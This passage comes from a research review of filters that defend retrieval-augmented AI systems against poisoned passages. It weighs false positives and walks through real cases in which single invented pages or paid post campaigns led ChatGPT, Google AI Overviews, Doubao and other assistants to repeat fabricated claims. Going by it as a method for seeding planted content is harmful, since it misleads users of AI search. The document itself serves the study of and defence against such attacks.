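This matters most if a person has to investigate each flag. When a filter drops flagged passages without review, Choudhary and colleagues argue that false alarms do little harm, because removing one honest passage from a mostly honest set rarely changes the answer. If so, the effect of a removal on the answer matters more than whether the flag was correct.

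A rough check against their own results supports their claim that dropping an honest passage usually does no harm. With α = ∞, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B lost an average of 5.2 percentage points of accuracy on clean sets of passages across the three sets of questions, and the filter removed a passage from 24% of those clean sets. If the removals caused the entire loss, about one in five of them turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The filter also reorders the passages, which may account for some of the loss.

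The total loss can still be large because clean questions are so much more common. If one question in 10,000 is attacked, a loss of 5.2 points means that about 520 more questions go unanswered or are answered wrongly for each attack the filter could stop. The filter could be worth using if the attacked question concerned a drug dose and the others were trivia, but not if all the errors were equally serious. An operator could also run the filter only on sensitive subjects.

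Filters that don't reduce accuracy on clean sets largely avoid this problem. ReliabilityRAG caused little or no loss of accuracy on clean sets in its designers' tests, so it could remove honest passages from many sets without making the answers worse overall. It also stopped the fewest PoisonedRAG attacks of the filters in the re-test.

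## Evidence from deployed systems and from honest documents that look planted

In most of the experiments, the collection contained at least one honest answer to each question. On the open web, an attacker can choose a question that nobody has answered yet. Reporters and researchers have tried this on public search assistants, and in these cases some of the expected signs of poisoning cannot appear.

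### Answers taken from one invented page

In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He invented a contest in South Dakota, ranked himself first and filled the other places with fictional reporters and real ones who had given permission. He says in Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within 24 hours. The OECD's incident record, *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews.

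The companies told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. He had also invented a ranking of traffic police by hula-hoop skill. When his interviewer searched for it during the recording, Google's AI Overview still named the fictional officers. Southern (2026) reported in June, in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers.

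Other pages probably didn't address the hot-dog question. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic, which makes it easy for one page to dominate. Other pages could still have existed, but it seems unlikely that anyone else had ranked technology reporters by how many hot dogs they ate.

No other page gave a competing answer, so there was no contradiction to detect. The model's attention probably concentrated on Germain's page, the only one with names to copy, and an attention filter might have removed it. The title shares most of its words with the obvious question, but the article also describes several people, so its Freq-Density would depend on which part the system retrieved. Its embedding could be far from the others just because the other pages were about something else. All these measurements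 could have been the same if the contest had been real and Germain had reported it honestly.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published an article about a supposed later contest in Paris, with herself in first place, but the assistant she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks the main reason was that other pages now supported his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated it while explaining that it was false. This time the pages did contradict each other, but a filter that keeps the largest consistent group could easily have favoured Germain's invention over Notopoulos's, especially if a model extracted his name from the article debunking it.

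*How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, July 2026) describes a similar case that no experimenter set up. While investigating a Texas businessman for ProPublica, Elliott found the website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a company the man had incorporated. According to the website, the company had more than 850 employees and could store 28 million barrels of oil at six sites around the world. The company was legally registered, but the website was fictional, and Elliott describes an "AI-fueled feedback loop" between the website and Google's unreliable answers.

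Elliott and his colleagues could find no other trace of the chief executive or the chief technology officer online. The telephone numbers matched those of a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a gynaecologist's office. A filter that measures wording, embeddings or attention would not check telephone numbers. A contradiction filter would find this conflict only if the system also retrieved the caterer's page and compared the numbers.

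### A field test on ten search assistants

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten assistants in spring 2026, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and several Chinese services. They invented a concept, confirmed that it did not already appear on the web, and published an article about it on each of nine websites that the assistants often cite. Eight of the ten assistants cited at least one of the articles within a week.

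That result involved nine articles, but a single article can be enough to appear among an answer's sources. For one topic in another test, the researchers posted only one article, on the Chinese website Sohu, and asked all ten assistants five questions about the topic. The assistants cited the post 24 times in total, although ChatGPT and Qwen never did.

Being cited doesn't mean that the false content reaches the answer. To measure this, Liu and colleagues put distinctive phrases and numbers in their posts and looked for them in the answers. They counted from the day each assistant first cited them:

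| Topic | Assistants that cited the posts | Answers that cited them | Answers that repeated a distinctive detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on a widely discussed subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The opinion topic fits the idea that existing pages protect an answer. The invented product had no existing pages either, yet assistants rarely repeated its details, so competition from existing pages cannot be the only factor. The kind of question may also matter, but Liu and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause.

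They also paid a marketing service $14 to promote an invented research method. Within 28 minutes, the service had published 13 posts on five websites. An hour later Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited one of them and repeated the invented terms. A cluster filter is meant to detect groups of posts like these about the same invention, but it could do so only if the assistant retrieved several of them.

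Liu and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate posts that appear at almost the same time, or for accounts that suddenly change subject. A filter that sees only the retrieved text would miss most of these signs, because they concern how the posts were published. The researchers haven't tested the signs as a defence, and they write that the detection and false-positive rates are unknown.

### What one successful page can prove

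Germain's experiment shows that one page can determine the answer to at least one question, and that whatever filters Google and OpenAI were using didn't stop it. It doesn't show which filters they used or how many other planted pages those filters blocked. People who try this and fail also have less reason to write about it, although Notopoulos did.

Success in one such case does not mean the next will succeed. Germain succeeded with a page on his own website, but when Liu and colleagues published 40 posts about a little-known place on their own WordPress site, no assistant cited any of them within a week. Germain's site may have had a better reputation with search engines, or his question may have had even fewer competing pages.

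Germain says that companies manipulate AI answers on a massive scale, including answers about health and personal finance. He mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product or service cited a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. The study measured self-promotion, which can be honest, rather than how often answers were false. Liu and colleagues tested ten more invented topics, each with three posts. The posts had some effect on nine of the topics, and 29% of all answers repeated a planted detail. But they chose topics with no competition, so this rate is weak evidence of how often attacks on ordinary questions would succeed.

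There is also little public evidence on how well operators' defences work. In June, Montti (2026) reported in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* that content-quality filters may no longer be enough against AI-generated spam. In September, Montti (2026) reported in *Google Has Deployed A New AI Spam Detector Called SAFE* that Google was using a new detector for it. Detecting AI-generated spam is a different task from detecting planted false answers, since people also write false pages and some AI-generated pages are true. None of these reports and studies gives an operator's figures for how well a filter against planted answers performs on live traffic.

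### An honest news report under the same filters

The first report of a new fact is in the same position as a single planted passage. Suppose that builders have just finished the last of the Sagrada Família's six central towers, and a news site publishes this invented report:

> All six planned central towers of the Sagrada Família are now complete, the builders announced on Friday.

A user asks how many of the Sagrada Família's six planned central towers are complete. The system retrieves ten passages: this report, four older articles that give the number as five, and five descriptions of the church that give no number.

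A perplexity filter would probably keep the report because it is ordinary prose, but FilterRAG would remove it. If we again don't count "of", "the" and "are" as matches, seven of the report's 16 different words match the question or the answer: "six", "planned", "central", "towers", "Sagrada", "Família" and "complete". Its Freq-Density is therefore 7/16 = 0.44, more than twice the threshold of 0.2. The same sentence might pass the filter inside a long article, but news agencies often publish the first report of an event as a sentence or two.

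The report's embedding is likely to be close to those of the four older articles, because all five passages are about finished towers. An outlier detector would then have no basis for flagging the report. GuardRAG might put all five passages into one cluster and delete them, leaving the model without any number. If only the four older articles formed a cluster, GuardRAG would delete those and keep the report. The model would then give the right answer, but only because the outdated articles resembled each other.

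The Attention-Variance Filter's effect depends on the model's first answer. If the model answers "six", it probably attends strongly to the report. Suppose the report receives 30% of the attention and the other nine passages share the rest equally. The variance is then (30 − 10)²/9 = 44, well above the threshold of 26.2, so the filter drops the report. If the model answers "five", its attention is probably spread over the four older articles, and the filter may drop nothing. The filter is therefore most likely to remove the report when the model was about to answer correctly.

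ReliabilityRAG would drop the report even if it ranked first. The model answers "six" from the report, "five" from each of the four older articles and "I don't know" from the rest. The four older articles agree with each other and the report contradicts them all, so they form the largest consistent group. RobustRAG's decoding version would also answer "five", because four passages support that answer and only one supports "six". TrustRAG's second stage might discard the report too, since a model trained before Friday can't have learned that the sixth tower was finished.

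FilterRAG and ReliabilityRAG would therefore delete the only up-to-date passage, and the attention filter would also delete it if the model relied heavily enough on that passage. All three methods would have treated a planted report with the same wording the same way while the sixth tower was still unfinished.

### Corrections and pages that are the only source

A correction also starts out in the minority. Like a CorruptRAG passage, it often calls the old answer outdated and gives a new one, so a filter that learned to reject this pattern would also reject many real corrections.

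Some evidence suggests that corrections already have trouble reaching users. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published articles about it. The chatbots may not have retrieved those articles. Even if they had, a filter that keeps the largest group of passages that agree would have removed the correction whenever pages repeating the claim outnumbered pages correcting it.

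*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes a similar conflict. Makosiewicz spread three made-up stories online about an invented paperweight company, Xarumei. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he then put 56 questions to eight AI platforms, and almost all of them used the made-up information even though the company's official FAQ explicitly denied it. Search Engine Journal objected that the FAQ was also fiction, since the company did not exist, so the models were not choosing between truth and lies.

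That is a fair objection to his conclusion that the most detailed story wins "even if it's false". The experiment still shows that a published denial doesn't reliably stop an assistant from repeating a claim. A denial can also be little help to a contradiction filter, because it may reject one answer without giving another. If the model answers "I don't know" when given only the denial, ReliabilityRAG excludes the denial before checking for contradictions.

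Filtering out the only source on an obscure question is a different problem, because no other passage can replace it. Suppose a village club publishes the results of its annual pie-eating contest, and nobody else writes about them. If a user asks who won, the club's page is in the same position as Germain's, because it contains the words of the question and the only available answer. It should therefore draw much of the model's attention, and no other page contradicts it. ReliabilityRAG would keep both pages, but a strict attention filter could remove them.

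Choudhary and colleagues argue that removing one honest passage rarely changes the answer, but that doesn't apply to the club's page. If the filter removes it, the user gets no answer or a guess. A single planted page also has the least competition on obscure questions, so the operator can't simply turn the filter off for them.

### How often honest documents contradict each other

Contradiction would be a strong sign of an attack if honest documents rarely contradicted each other. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, examined this with 458 questions and an average of 9.2 search results for each. Two trained annotators labelled how the results for each question related to one another and settled their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels:

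| Relationship between the results | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? |
| Different answers that can all be right | 115 | What does "CI" mean in the police? (confidential informant or circle inspector) |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? |
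| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? |

The last three groups, which contain incompatible answers, make up 182 of the 458 questions (40%), but only five of the 182 involved misinformation. Even those five were not necessarily attacks, because the researchers' definition includes honest mistakes. In the *Prison Break* example, one page gives the release date as 30 May 2017, the day the season ended, probably because someone confused the two dates.

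These percentages don't represent ordinary searches, because Cattan and colleagues took many of the questions from datasets known to produce conflicts. They warn that the mix may not match what search engines return. They also suggest that misinformation was rare partly because search engines demote misleading pages. A company's private collection might have fewer bad pages, or more outdated ones if nobody removes old files.

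Other estimates also suggest that natural conflict is common. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding by a different team (Liu et al., 2025) that 25% of open-domain questions retrieve contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports conflicts for about 68% of the questions in AmbigQA, a set of 1,000 ambiguous questions. The higher rate is unsurprising because an ambiguous question can have several correct answers.

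If the 25% figure is roughly right for an operator's users, a detector that treats every contradiction as an attack would flag about a quarter of clean questions. If attacks are as rare as in the earlier one-in-10,000 example, almost none of those flags would be correct. The actual rate could be higher or lower, depending on how the detector compares passages. Cattan and colleagues found that short search snippets gave several dates for when Toyota "first came", while the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of the first car. A filter that compares only short answers loses the same context and could also mistake "confidential informant" and "circle inspector" for a contradiction.

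ReliabilityRAG chooses between conflicting passages without raising an alarm, so the harm depends on which ones it keeps. For the question about same-sex marriage, three results gave 37, 38 and 35 countries. Each number contradicts the other two, so if the filter had only these three passages, it would keep whichever ranked highest. If they were ranked in the order that Cattan and colleagues print them, it would keep 37, although 38 is presumably the most recent figure. For the question about fasting, keeping the largest consistent group would hide a real disagreement from the user. Cattan and colleagues recommend a neutral summary of both sides in that case. When the conflict comes from outdated pages, they recommend giving the most recent information.

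A system that followed this advice would first have to identify the kind of conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reproduces the instructions that Cattan and colleagues gave to a language model for this task. In the example of outdated information, articles from before a change give one answer and later articles give another. In the example of misinformation, one source gives the correct city and another the wrong one. A model can recognise outdated information from the dates, unless an attacker has faked them, but it needs the correct answer to recognise misinformation.
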